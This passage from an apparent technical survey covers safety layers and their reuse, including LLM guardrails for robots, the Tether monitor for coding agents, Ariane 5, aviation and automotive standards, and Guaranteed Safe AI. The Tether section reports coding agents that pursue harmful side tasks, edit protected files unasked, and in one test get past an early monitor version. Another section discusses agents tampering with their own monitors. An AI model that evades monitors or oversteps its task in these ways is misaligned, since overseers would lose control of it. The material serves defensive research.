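AgentSpec did much worse than in its developers' own test, although the instructions came from the same benchmark. It never intervened in 80 percent of the harmful cases. This is more likely because many of the hazards fell outside its rules than because the instructions were disguised, since a rule against pouring water on a laptop should apply however the request is worded. AgentSpec still added almost no delay, and the robot completed nearly as many safe tasks as without it.

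RoboSafe used a language model to write safety conditions for a robot's actions. It prevented the most hazards, but the robot completed only 11 percent of its safe tasks, compared with 65 percent without a safeguard.

The Llama Guard result is the most encouraging for reuse. Its developers built it to screen conversations about images. When it checked the text of a robot's instructions, it prevented about as many hazards as EMBGuard, which was designed for robots, and it rarely refused a safe instruction. When it checked the robot's plans, it refused eight times as many safe instructions. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that single steps of a plan can look dangerous out of context. The guard therefore transferred to robots, but only for the kind of text it was trained on.

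Adding a camera image to the text made both Llama Guard and EMBGuard worse at preventing hazards. A picture of an ordinary kitchen may make a dangerous instruction look harmless. This is a concern for robots because whether an action is dangerous often depends on what is nearby.

The researchers also tested the easiest degree of reuse by replacing GPT-4o with another planner, DeepSeek-V3.2. Llama Guard and AgentSpec prevented hazards about as well as before, but the hazard rate rose from 5.8 to 15.1 percent with RoboSafe and from 13.4 to 24.6 percent with MADRA, in which several language models debate each instruction. Some of the attacks adapt to the planner, so a guard that works well with one planner may need retesting with another.

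Some newer guards try to predict what an action will lead to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this with four language models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. When a forecast of a bad outcome could block an action, all four models followed the safety rules more closely in the office work. In the household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 20 to 33 percent for one model and fell for the other three.

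With these forecasts, the agents also processed 6.31 times as much text per task in the office work and 3.15 times as much in the household. Some of the safety gains remained even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the forecasts, so the agents may have benefited from having to reconsider an action, whatever the forecast was.

### Turning laboratory rules into monitors

Laboratories already have written safety rules, but they are for people. LabGuard, described by Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, translates them into monitors for laboratory robots. For example, a safety sheet for hydrochloric acid may forbid mixing it with sodium hypochlorite, which is found in bleach. A language model turns this sentence into a form with fixed fields:

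- Type of rule: incompatible chemicals.
- Substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite.
- Actions covered: pouring, transferring and mixing.
- Condition: the target container must not already hold an incompatible substance.
- Severity and response: high, block the action.

A compiler then chooses the matching check from a library and fills in the substances and limits. It rejects any form that is incomplete or needs a check the library lacks. The language model runs before the robot starts, and ordinary code checks the robot's actions.

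Yang and colleagues trained the model on 203 laboratory rules, each in several wordings. The rules came from four kinds of source, including safety manuals and a chemical database. When the researchers tested the model on each kind after training it on the other three, it got the exact condition right only 23 percent of the time. It was much better at identifying which actions a rule covers, which often matters more because the library supplies most of the remaining logic.

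Unsafe events occurred in 23.8 percent of simulated runs with LabGuard's monitors, 39.5 percent with monitors from the same language model before training, and 34.2 percent with monitors from a simple text-matching program. Because all of these runs had monitors, the reduction from 39.5 percent that Yang and colleagues report measures the benefit of better translation, not the benefit of having a monitor.

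Another test used 70 unsafe scenarios. LabGuard caught 41 of them, and monitors built from correct human translations caught 54, so better translation would help with at most 13 more. Catching the other 16 would require new code for kinds of check that the library did not contain, such as tracking the heat from a chemical reaction. Even the monitors built from correct translations raised false alarms in four of 30 safe scenarios.

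In a separate test, the robot had to pour a liquid under the control of a weak policy. The full safety layer raised its success rate from 10 to 40 percent and cut rule violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. The most effective single part, a filter that limited the robot's speed and working area, does not depend on the written rules.

All these tests took place in simulation, where the monitor has access to the contents, volume and temperature of every container. In a real laboratory, a mislabeled flask could make a rule fail even if it had been translated perfectly.

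### Tether, a verified policy engine

AgentSpec's rules for code look for signs of danger in a program before it runs. It can be very hard to tell from a program's text which files it will open or what it will send over the network. Tether, described by Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, runs the command first and then decides whether to keep the result:

1. It runs the command in a temporary layer on top of the computer's files, so that the originals do not change.
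2. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back any network traffic.
3. It translates these records into 11 basic kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
4. It checks the actions against a policy. If they pass, it makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

A safety layer for software can run an action on trial and discard the changes if the result is unsafe. The trial run replaces the predictive model that layers for cars and aircraft need, and discarding the changes is a fallback that is nearly always available. A robot's safety layer cannot work this way, because the robot cannot undo an action such as pouring water onto a laptop.

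Tether also remembers where information has gone. Each file has a label, which can be public, internal, sensitive or secret in ascending order. Let σ(f) be the label of file f, and T the highest label of anything the agent has read so far. In simplified form, the rules are:

If the agent reads f, T becomes max(T, σ(f)).

If the agent writes to f, σ(f) becomes max(σ(f), T).

If the agent copies f to g, σ(g) becomes σ(f).

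The agent may upload f to an outside site only if max(T, σ(f)) is public.

Suppose an agent uploads a public status report, then copies a sensitive inventory file over the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copied information keeps its sensitive label. Labels stay with information through any number of copies. A rule based only on the command would have to treat both uploads alike.

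Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean so they could prove statements about the policy for sequences of any length. One of their seven results is that an agent that starts without secret data never receives any. The proof uses an invariant, like the one for the braking robot. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

They tested Tether on recordings of coding agents from two benchmarks. Some of the agents did only their assigned work, while others also pursued a harmful side task. For comparison, they used Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command:

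| | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode with its standard rules | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

Auto Mode sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run, and giving it Tether's exact policy did not make it apply the policy consistently. Tether always gives the same verdict for the same recorded actions.

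The same 24 rules covered both benchmarks, which together include 98 computing environments. For each task, the researchers set only the labels and the lists of permitted files and sites, using the task description. This is the best evidence in this field that a set of rules can carry over to new tasks. Someone still has to specify which files are sensitive on each new computer, just as someone has to supply the braking figures in RSS.

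However, the perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can trace every action. The test excluded runs that used databases or programs running in the background, though Tether can block such operations outright. It also excluded harm that depends on the meaning of a change, such as a malicious edit to code the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22 percent in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make.

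The researchers also refined the policy on recordings from the benchmarks until it no longer blocked too many harmless runs, so the false-alarm rate may be higher on new work. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from agents that edited protected files without being asked, which many users would want to know about. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through all files. Because the search also opens secret files, Tether treats the agent as having read them and blocks what it does next. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, about 98 percent of Tether's alarms would be false because of the base-rate problem.

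The proofs cover only what happens after Tether translates the operating system's records into basic actions. If the translation misses a copy, the policy uses the wrong label. Sistla and colleagues searched for such gaps with automatically generated chains of file operations and with an AI agent that tried to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts against an early version and in none against the third. Each success revealed a specific bug that they could fix, but the tests cannot rule out other bugs.

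### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

A software agent may be able to change files and settings on the computer that runs its safety layer, whereas an F-16 pilot can switch off Auto GCAS but cannot rewrite it during a flight. The agent's monitor and the monitor's rules and records must therefore be kept where the agent cannot alter them. This requirement falls under the fifth item on the checklist, authority over the actuators, because a layer has no real authority if the main controller can alter it.

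Tether's guarantee depends on this separation. Sistla and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the whole policy and controls every command the agent gives, but cannot change or bypass the monitor. They also have to trust the operating system and the software that records the commands. AgentSpec connects to the same framework that runs the agent, so whoever installs it has to protect its code and rules by other means.

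Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose a separate layer for robots that approves actions, monitors them as they run, handles recovery and lets a person take over. Operators can then change the policy without changing the agent, for instance when people enter the robot's workspace. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. When conditions became unsafe during an action, the robot carried on in 22.2 percent of cases with the layer and in every case without it. Safeguards that checked actions only in advance detected none of these changes.

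Keeping a guard model separate from the agent does not fully protect it, because it still has to read text from the agent or an attacker, which can mislead it. A monitor with fixed rules avoids this problem but can miss harm that its rules do not describe.

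## Ariane 5 and the certification of reused components

In most of the cases so far, the people who moved a safety layer to a new system had built it themselves or had full access to its design. In industry, one company often supplies a component and another installs it in a machine the supplier has never seen. The installer needs a written account of the supplier's assumptions. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because nobody had passed on such an assumption, and regulators and standards bodies now have rules that should prevent this.

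The component that failed on Ariane 5 was a sensor unit that measured the rocket's motion. It was not a safety layer, because it did not check or override anything. On the checklist of five things that a safety layer needs, it would come under the state estimate. The accident still matters for safety layers because engineers had reused a trusted component with a good record on a faster vehicle, where the conditions that had made it safe no longer held.

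### How the rocket was lost

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, units that each contain gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. They had the same hardware and software. One was active and the other ran on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the official report, both failed about 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, and the rocket broke up about two seconds later:

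1. The software in each unit calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It tried to convert this from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot be larger than 32,767, but the value was too large.
2. The conversion had no protection against this error, so each unit reported a failure and shut down its processor, as its specification required. The standby unit stopped first and the active one about 0.05 seconds later.
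3. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which was already off. The active unit had sent diagnostic data when it failed, and the main computer treated these as flight data.
4. From these data, the main computer calculated that the rocket had turned off course, which it had not. To correct this, it swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
5. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight. Aerodynamic forces tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

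### Why the software was safe on Ariane 4

The units were almost the same as those on Ariane 4, where this failure had never happened. The calculation that caused it had no purpose in flight. It aligned the unit before launch by working out the directions of down and north, which is possible only while the rocket stands still.

On Ariane 4, the alignment software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off in case the countdown stopped in its last few seconds. The launch team could then restart the countdown without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

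Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload within 80 percent of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three, including the one related to horizontal velocity, were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

This was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Suppose the number had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the limit. If it grew in proportion to horizontal velocity, it would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5.

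The Inquiry Board found nothing in the source code to justify the missing protection, so an outside reviewer could easily have overlooked the omission. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit with that trajectory. Engineers simulated whole flights with software models instead of the real units, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with data from the actual flight and reproduced the failure.

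### Why the identical backup did not help

A second identical unit protects against random hardware faults, which rarely affect both units on the same flight. A design error affects both units, because they run the same program on the same data. The Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme had planned only for random hardware faults. For this reason, the specification required a unit to shut down after any error and let the other take over.

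A separate, simpler fallback, as in Simplex, would not have saved Ariane 5 if it had relied on the same two inertial reference units for its data. The Inquiry Board recommended turning off the alignment software right after lift-off and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best available estimate.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists Ariane 5 among "system failures", which often come from unexpected interactions between components that each meet their requirements. The sensor units met their specification, but the specification was wrong for the new rocket.

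A collision monitor can have the same kind of hidden limit. Years of service on a slow vehicle provide no evidence about how the monitor behaves at speeds the vehicle never reached. The Inquiry Board concluded that suppliers should have to declare the operating limits of every mission-critical device, which would have let someone compare the unit's limits with the new trajectory.

### AC 20-148 for aircraft software

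The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers reusable aircraft software in a voluntary advisory circular, AC 20-148, *Reusable Software Components* (2004). The circular gives operating systems, software libraries and communication protocols as examples of what a company might build once for many aircraft. The FAA still lists the 2004 edition as active, though it refers to DO-178B, a 1992 standard for aircraft software that DO-178C has since replaced.

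DO-178B sets objectives for how developers plan, write and test software. For each one, the supplier of a reusable component declares:

- whether it seeks full, partial or no credit
- what it assumes about how others will use the component, for example that they will keep the same compiler and compiler settings
- what evidence it has
- what work remains for the company that installs the component, known as the integrator

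Full credit for an objective means the integrator has nothing left to do for it. If any work remains, the credit is partial, even if the supplier describes that work exactly. The supplier must also declare the component's limitations, known faults and data delays, and the effect of every setting the integrator can change.

The integrator must confirm that all the assumptions hold on the new aircraft. It also repeats the tests that depend on the new computer, such as those for timing, memory and the connection between software and hardware. It must investigate any safety problems earlier users have had with the component.

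Two of the reuse issues in the circular closely match what went wrong on Ariane 5. The first is unneeded functions, which the original system used but a later one does not. Developers must identify these and make sure they cannot switch on by accident. The second is robustness, since a component meant for many uses has to cope with values outside the expected range.

Once the first product containing the component is certified, the FAA writes an acceptance letter. Later projects can use the component without a new review of the supplier's data, provided it is unchanged, stays within its declared limits and raises no new concerns. The letter does not approve the component for any other aircraft, and each new user must still assess its safety in the new aircraft.

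### The safety element out of context in cars

Suppliers often develop a car part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives guidance on these parts in Part 10 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which explains the standard but adds no requirements. The 2018 edition is still current, but a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the next one began on 14 October 2026, according to ISO (2026).

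The supplier has to make assumptions about a vehicle that may not exist yet. *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), from the testing company Intertek, divides them into two groups. Assumptions of use include time limits and the safety mechanisms provided by the rest of the vehicle. Assumptions of environment include electrical connections, communication protocols and environmental limits. The supplier derives safety requirements from these assumptions, develops the part to meet them, and writes a safety manual on how to install, configure and test it.

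The car maker then has to establish that the assumptions are valid for its vehicle. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, find that the standard gives too little guidance on how to do this. They propose writing each assumption into a contract:

⟨A, G⟩: if the surroundings satisfy A, the component guarantees G.

Strong contracts must hold in every vehicle that uses the component, while weak ones apply only in some. The paper's example is software that moves a construction machine's lifting arm to a preset position and is reused on two machines. A strong contract could state which settings are permitted. A weak one could state how accurately the arm stops on a machine with particular physical properties.

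If the assumptions hold, the car maker can use the supplier's analyses and test results in its own safety case, the argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. No authority issues an acceptance letter as the FAA does. The supplier cannot complete the safety case alone, because the standard defines hazards for functions of a whole vehicle. It grades them by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could control the outcome. The same fault can therefore get a stricter grade in a different vehicle, and the supplier's evidence for the unchanged part may then be insufficient.

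ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions but not a system's nominal performance. The standard applies if a collision monitor misses a pedestrian because its computer fails, but not if the monitor works as designed and the design cannot detect pedestrians in fog.

### ASTM F3269 for safety layers on aircraft

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is the only one of the three documents that deals specifically with safety layers. The standards organisation ASTM International wrote it mainly for drones. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active, and the Japanese Standards Association includes it in the contents of the 2026 volume of ASTM standards.

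The standard requires a monitor, a fallback called the recovery function, an input manager that checks incoming data, and a switch that determines which commands reach the aircraft. Developers must show that all four are reliable, to a level that depends on how serious a failure would be, but they do not have to show this for the main controller. An appendix uses ground-collision avoidance as an example, with the pilot as the main controller.

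The developer has to state the limits that the aircraft must stay within and the threshold at which the layer takes over. It must also measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Finally, it has to calculate where the layer works:

covered states = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of states from which a particular recovery function is proven to work, and each M is the set of states in which a particular monitor is proven to detect trouble. If the monitors work up to 30 m/s but the recovery functions only up to 25 m/s, the layer covers speeds up to 25 m/s. The developer must make sure nobody relies on the layer outside the covered states.

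F3269 makes one "designer" responsible for everything, with no separation between the supplier's duties and the integrator's. The designer writes the requirements into the specification of the particular aircraft and verifies them there. The standard therefore gives no credit for moving a layer to another aircraft, and it states that it "does not suggest a one-size-fits-all strategy".

The standard does make it easier to replace the main controller on the same aircraft. ASTM revised it so that developers can upgrade the controller after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. Such a replacement is the easiest of the three degrees of reuse.

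### A collision monitor moved from a van to a lorry

Suppose a supplier sells a collision monitor for delivery vans, and a lorry maker wants to use it. The monitor brakes when the distance to an obstacle falls to vt + v²/2a, the stopping distance for speed v, delay t and deceleration a. The supplier has declared the conditions it assumed, and the lorry maker compares them with measurements from its own vehicle:

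| | Declared for the van | Measured on the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed | 15 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Delay from sensor reading to braking | at most 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Deceleration when fully loaded | at least 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Distance at which the sensor detects obstacles | at least 40 m | 40 m |

The lorry meets only the last condition. At 15 m/s, the unchanged monitor would trigger the brakes 23.3 m from an obstacle, but the lorry needs 35.6 m to stop. It would travel 7.5 m before the brakes took effect and hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

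Even if the supplier made the delay and the deceleration adjustable so that the lorry maker can enter its own figures, an error like the one on Ariane 5 could still occur. Suppose the software stores the stopping distance in tenths of a metre as an 8-bit number, which can't exceed 255. The van never needs more than 233, so the programmers saw no reason to protect the calculation against overflow. The lorry needs 356. On many computers the number would wrap around to 100, and the monitor would wait until the obstacle was 10 m away before braking. The lorry would then hit it at about 14 m/s, almost its full speed.

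The supplier can prevent this by declaring the largest stopping distance the software can store. The lorry maker can find the error by testing the monitor with its own settings over the full range of speeds.

Even with correct arithmetic, the lorry cannot use the monitor at its top speed of 20 m/s, because it needs 60 m to stop and the sensor detects obstacles only 40 m ahead. That range is enough for speeds up to 16 m/s, but the supplier tested the software only up to 15 m/s, so the lorry maker must either limit the lorry to 15 m/s or ask the supplier to extend the tests.

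The lorry maker can reuse the supplier's evidence that the code calculates the formula correctly for all speeds and settings within the declared ranges, but not the evidence from tests on the van. It has to measure braking with a full load and on wet roads, check that the sensor still works when mounted higher up, and find out how often the monitor brakes for no reason.

### How standards treat learned components

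Under ASTM F3269, a neural network can fly the aircraft as long as a reliable layer guards it. The standard lists machine learning as one reason a function may be impossible to certify by the usual methods. It does not forbid a learned monitor, but the developer would have to provide the same level of evidence for it as for any other monitor.

A network could also supply data to the layer. The input manager may accept data from an unproven source after checking that they are within range and consistent with other measurements. For instance, if a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, the input manager can compare the estimate with radar and reject sudden jumps. But if the network misses the obstacle, the input manager has no estimate to check.

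AC 20-148 would be difficult to apply to a learned monitor. It calls for developers to trace each requirement through the code to its tests, but nobody can trace a safety requirement to particular weights in a neural network. A retrained monitor would also count as a changed component, so its acceptance letter would no longer apply. The failure detector that Jadhav and colleagues retrain after each run would lose its acceptance after the first run.

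ISO has started to address learned components in cars. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the safety company UL, predicts that the new edition will come out in 2027, adapt the software rules to machine learning and align with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. The draft may still change. In ISO's October 2026 entry, the scope of Part 8, on supporting processes, covers the qualification of software components but does not mention machine learning.

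In the June 2025 version of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby explain why engineers find learned components hard to approve. Testing alone cannot show that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how it works, which they do not have for neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want to trust learned components as little as possible and guard them with simpler systems that engineers can verify.

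They acknowledge that this is difficult when the guard needs a neural network to recognise its surroundings, as it usually does on a self-driving car. For such cases they suggest several layers of protection, different methods of detection and very narrow operating domains. A guard that uses machine learning would have a simpler guard of its own, and the last guard in the chain would be conventional software.

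### From one industry to another

Approval in one industry does not automatically qualify a safety component for another under any of the three documents. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in all industries, but each industry is expected to base its own rules on it. According to ISO, car makers could not use it directly because it was written with industrial plants in mind, where engineers can install a separate protection system and then validate it on site. A car's safety depends on its ordinary control systems, and its maker has to validate the design before mass production. IEC 61508 and ISO's car standard also define their safety levels differently, so a level in one has no exact equivalent in the other.

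Evidence from one industry can still be useful in another. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) examines whether aircraft makers could use chips developed for the strictest automotive safety level. The chip maker's certified development process and safety manual could support the aircraft maker's case for approval, but the aircraft maker would still have to satisfy the manual's assumptions and aviation's own requirements.

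According to ISO, Part 8 of the draft ISO 26262 includes a process for integrating safety-related systems developed under other rules. This process allows a component from another industry to be used in a car, but its approval in that industry is not enough on its own.

ASTM F3269 allows aircraft to use car parts that have a long service record, even if the parts do not meet aviation's development rules. But it suggests them only for the main controller, which the safety layer does not rely on to work correctly. To use a car's collision monitor as the safety layer, an aircraft maker would have to show that the monitor meets the aviation requirements for that role.

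## Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal for a general verified gatekeeper

Under the standards for aircraft and cars, each company states its own assumptions and gathers its own evidence for each product. Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to build one set of mathematical tools that could do much of this work in any domain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the approach. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) is the first plan for a British research programme on the idea. In it, Dalrymple calls the result a "gatekeeper" and hopes to show that it can be a "viable, universal solution" for many uses of AI.

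The argument for Guaranteed Safe AI starts from the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

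### World model, specification and verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

The world model is necessary because the same output can be harmless or deadly depending on where it is used. For example, whether an AI should be allowed to open a valve depends on what is in the pipe.

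Dalrymple gives a sample specification, which in words is:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

The comparison holds the weather and other people's choices fixed. Doing nothing is a better baseline for some systems than for others. If an AI adjusts an electricity grid, doing nothing may leave the grid as its operators run it, but if the controller of a car at 20 m/s does nothing, the car crashes. Many of the people the AI might hurt would also be hurt in that crash, so the specification would not count the harm to them. Engineers would need a different baseline for the car, such as a careful human driver.

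The verifier's evidence can be a proof certificate. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one, just as multiplying numbers is easier than factoring a large one. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof while a small trusted program checks it. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of code are enough for the checker.

A gatekeeper can approve a whole controller before anyone uses it, or approve each output while the system runs. Only the second kind is a safety layer. Dalrymple and colleagues include both kinds and recommend run-time monitoring even for a system with a proof.

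### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on its own scale:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standard tests |
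| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for limited properties | tests with randomised conditions |
| 4 | models proven to be sound simplifications of physical law | logic, with neural networks for some concepts | automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | parts written by AI and audited by people | the same search, using the AI's internal states |
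| 6 | | hand-written, for comprehensive properties | a method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything people might want in any context | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | the same, with known coverage after a limited time |
| 9 | | | a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level for one part does not make up for a low level for another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only that the AI is safe in the simulator.

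The guarantee can also include doubts about the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The real system then meets its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a controller that takes ten steps a second and an ε of one in a million, this gives 96.5 percent for an hour and 42 percent for a day. Keeping the doubt below one in a billion for an hour would require an ε of about three in 100 trillion, and it is hard to see what measurements could support that figure. The real system may do better than this limit, because an error in the model does not always lead to harm.

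Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This makes each proof easier, but uncertainty about the model still accumulates from one period to the next unless engineers check the model against new measurements in the meantime.

### A self-driving car as an example

One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a self-driving car that must meet a full specification in listed scenarios and a smaller core specification everywhere else.

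The full specification is a rulebook in which some rules rank above others, so avoiding a pedestrian could rank above staying in the lane. The world model covers the rest of the car, the road, the weather, and how other people behave. Experts write some of it, and the car's developers learn the rest from data. The driving system can contain neural networks that nobody can specify or verify individually, because the specification applies to what the whole car does.

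While the car drives, monitors check whether the assumptions in the world model still hold. If those assumptions are about to fail, a backup system takes over. It follows the smaller specification and uses a world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

Suppose the main model assumes a dry road, where the car can brake at 6 m/s², and the backup assumes only 3 m/s². At 20 m/s with a half-second delay, the car needs about 43 m to stop under the first assumption and 77 m under the second. If the monitor detects the rain when an obstacle is 43 m away, the backup takes over too late and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The monitor therefore has to act on a forecast of rain, or the main system has to keep the longer distance whenever rain is possible.

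This design is a Simplex architecture with a proof for each controller. Its monitor compares the world with a model, as ModelPlex does, so it can catch a false assumption even if the controller has made no mistake.

### What a new domain would reuse

In Dalrymple's plan, all domains would share a language for writing models and specifications, a proof checker, and AI systems that help experts write the models and search for proofs. Experts in each field would define things such as roads or pipes, which would not be built into the language. People would review every change.

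Suppose engineers have built a gatekeeper for an electricity grid and now want one for vaccine deliveries. The grid model describes power flows and the limits of each line, and its specification caps the chance of a blackout. The vaccine model has to describe stocks, delivery times and spoilage, and its specification might cap the chance that a clinic runs out. Engineers would have to write nearly all of the vaccine model and specification from scratch. They could still connect the two models, because a power cut warms clinics' vaccine refrigerators. Dalrymple wants models to fit together in this way and gives the example of a lockdown that changes the demand for electricity.

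Replacing the AI within one domain would take much less work, because the model and specification would already exist and engineers would need only a new proof. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with thorough testing, which developers must repeat for every new AI system.

The shared tools help with two of the five things a safety layer needs, the model of motion and the failure set. They do not provide sensors, a fallback or authority over the actuators.

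### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, is funding this work with £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The 2024 plan had three parts: tools for models and proofs, machine learning to produce controllers that the tools could verify, and applications. Dalrymple suggested grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and 5G networks as early applications, and wanted at least one organisation to use a gatekeeper in its real operations.

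ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. Nine teams took part in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a programme team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes.

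In November 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills without the programme's help. ARIA then also cancelled the second phase of physical applications. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chatbot. According to ARIA, this depended on developers not making high-risk AI openly available, but that condition did not hold.

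Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. The plan moves the £18 million to the tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann also thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million in total. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the teams work in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting their goals. The theory teams, meanwhile, are defining the shared languages. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result as one definition about as long as a dissertation.

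Software is a sensible place to start because programs follow exact rules and engineers can test changes within minutes. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Ammann reports that its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But by changing its plan, ARIA dropped the most direct test of a general gatekeeper, which was to use the same tools on several very different physical systems. Ammann's plan still lists such systems as a later goal. One design in the plan combines a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for all three together.

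### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such strong guarantees cannot be achieved in the near term for nearly all the serious dangers of AI. Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful but thinks its supporters expect far too much from it.

Dickson argues that a proof applies to symbols and that the physical world has no complete set of rules that a computer could reason with. Engineers used formal verification on the landing computer of the Mars rover Perseverance. They showed that the computer's design contained no bugs of the kinds they checked for, but not that the rover would land safely. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

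Biology is harder still. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a verifier that approves a DNA sequence only if the risk of harmful use is low enough. Dickson points out that in 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage.

Even a perfect model would need accurate starting data. Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

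Dickson also doubts that a buyer could rely on a proof supplied with a product. The buyer can check the mathematics but cannot easily tell whether the actual machine matches the one the proof describes. The machine may have a faulty part or a hidden back door, so someone would have to keep inspecting it.

### Physical laws and missing measurements

Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that physicists do know the laws that govern everyday matter. Known particle physics and general relativity account for everything outside extreme conditions such as black holes. Engineers also have reliable models of fluids, materials and circuits.

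This answers the claim that no complete rules exist, but it does not make the rules usable. Nobody can calculate a tyre's grip from particle physics, so engineers measure it, and the result holds for the tyres and roads they tested.

Omohundro's better point is that a proof does not always require a simulation. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with no friction. Its energy E stays constant:

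E = ½mv² + ½kx²

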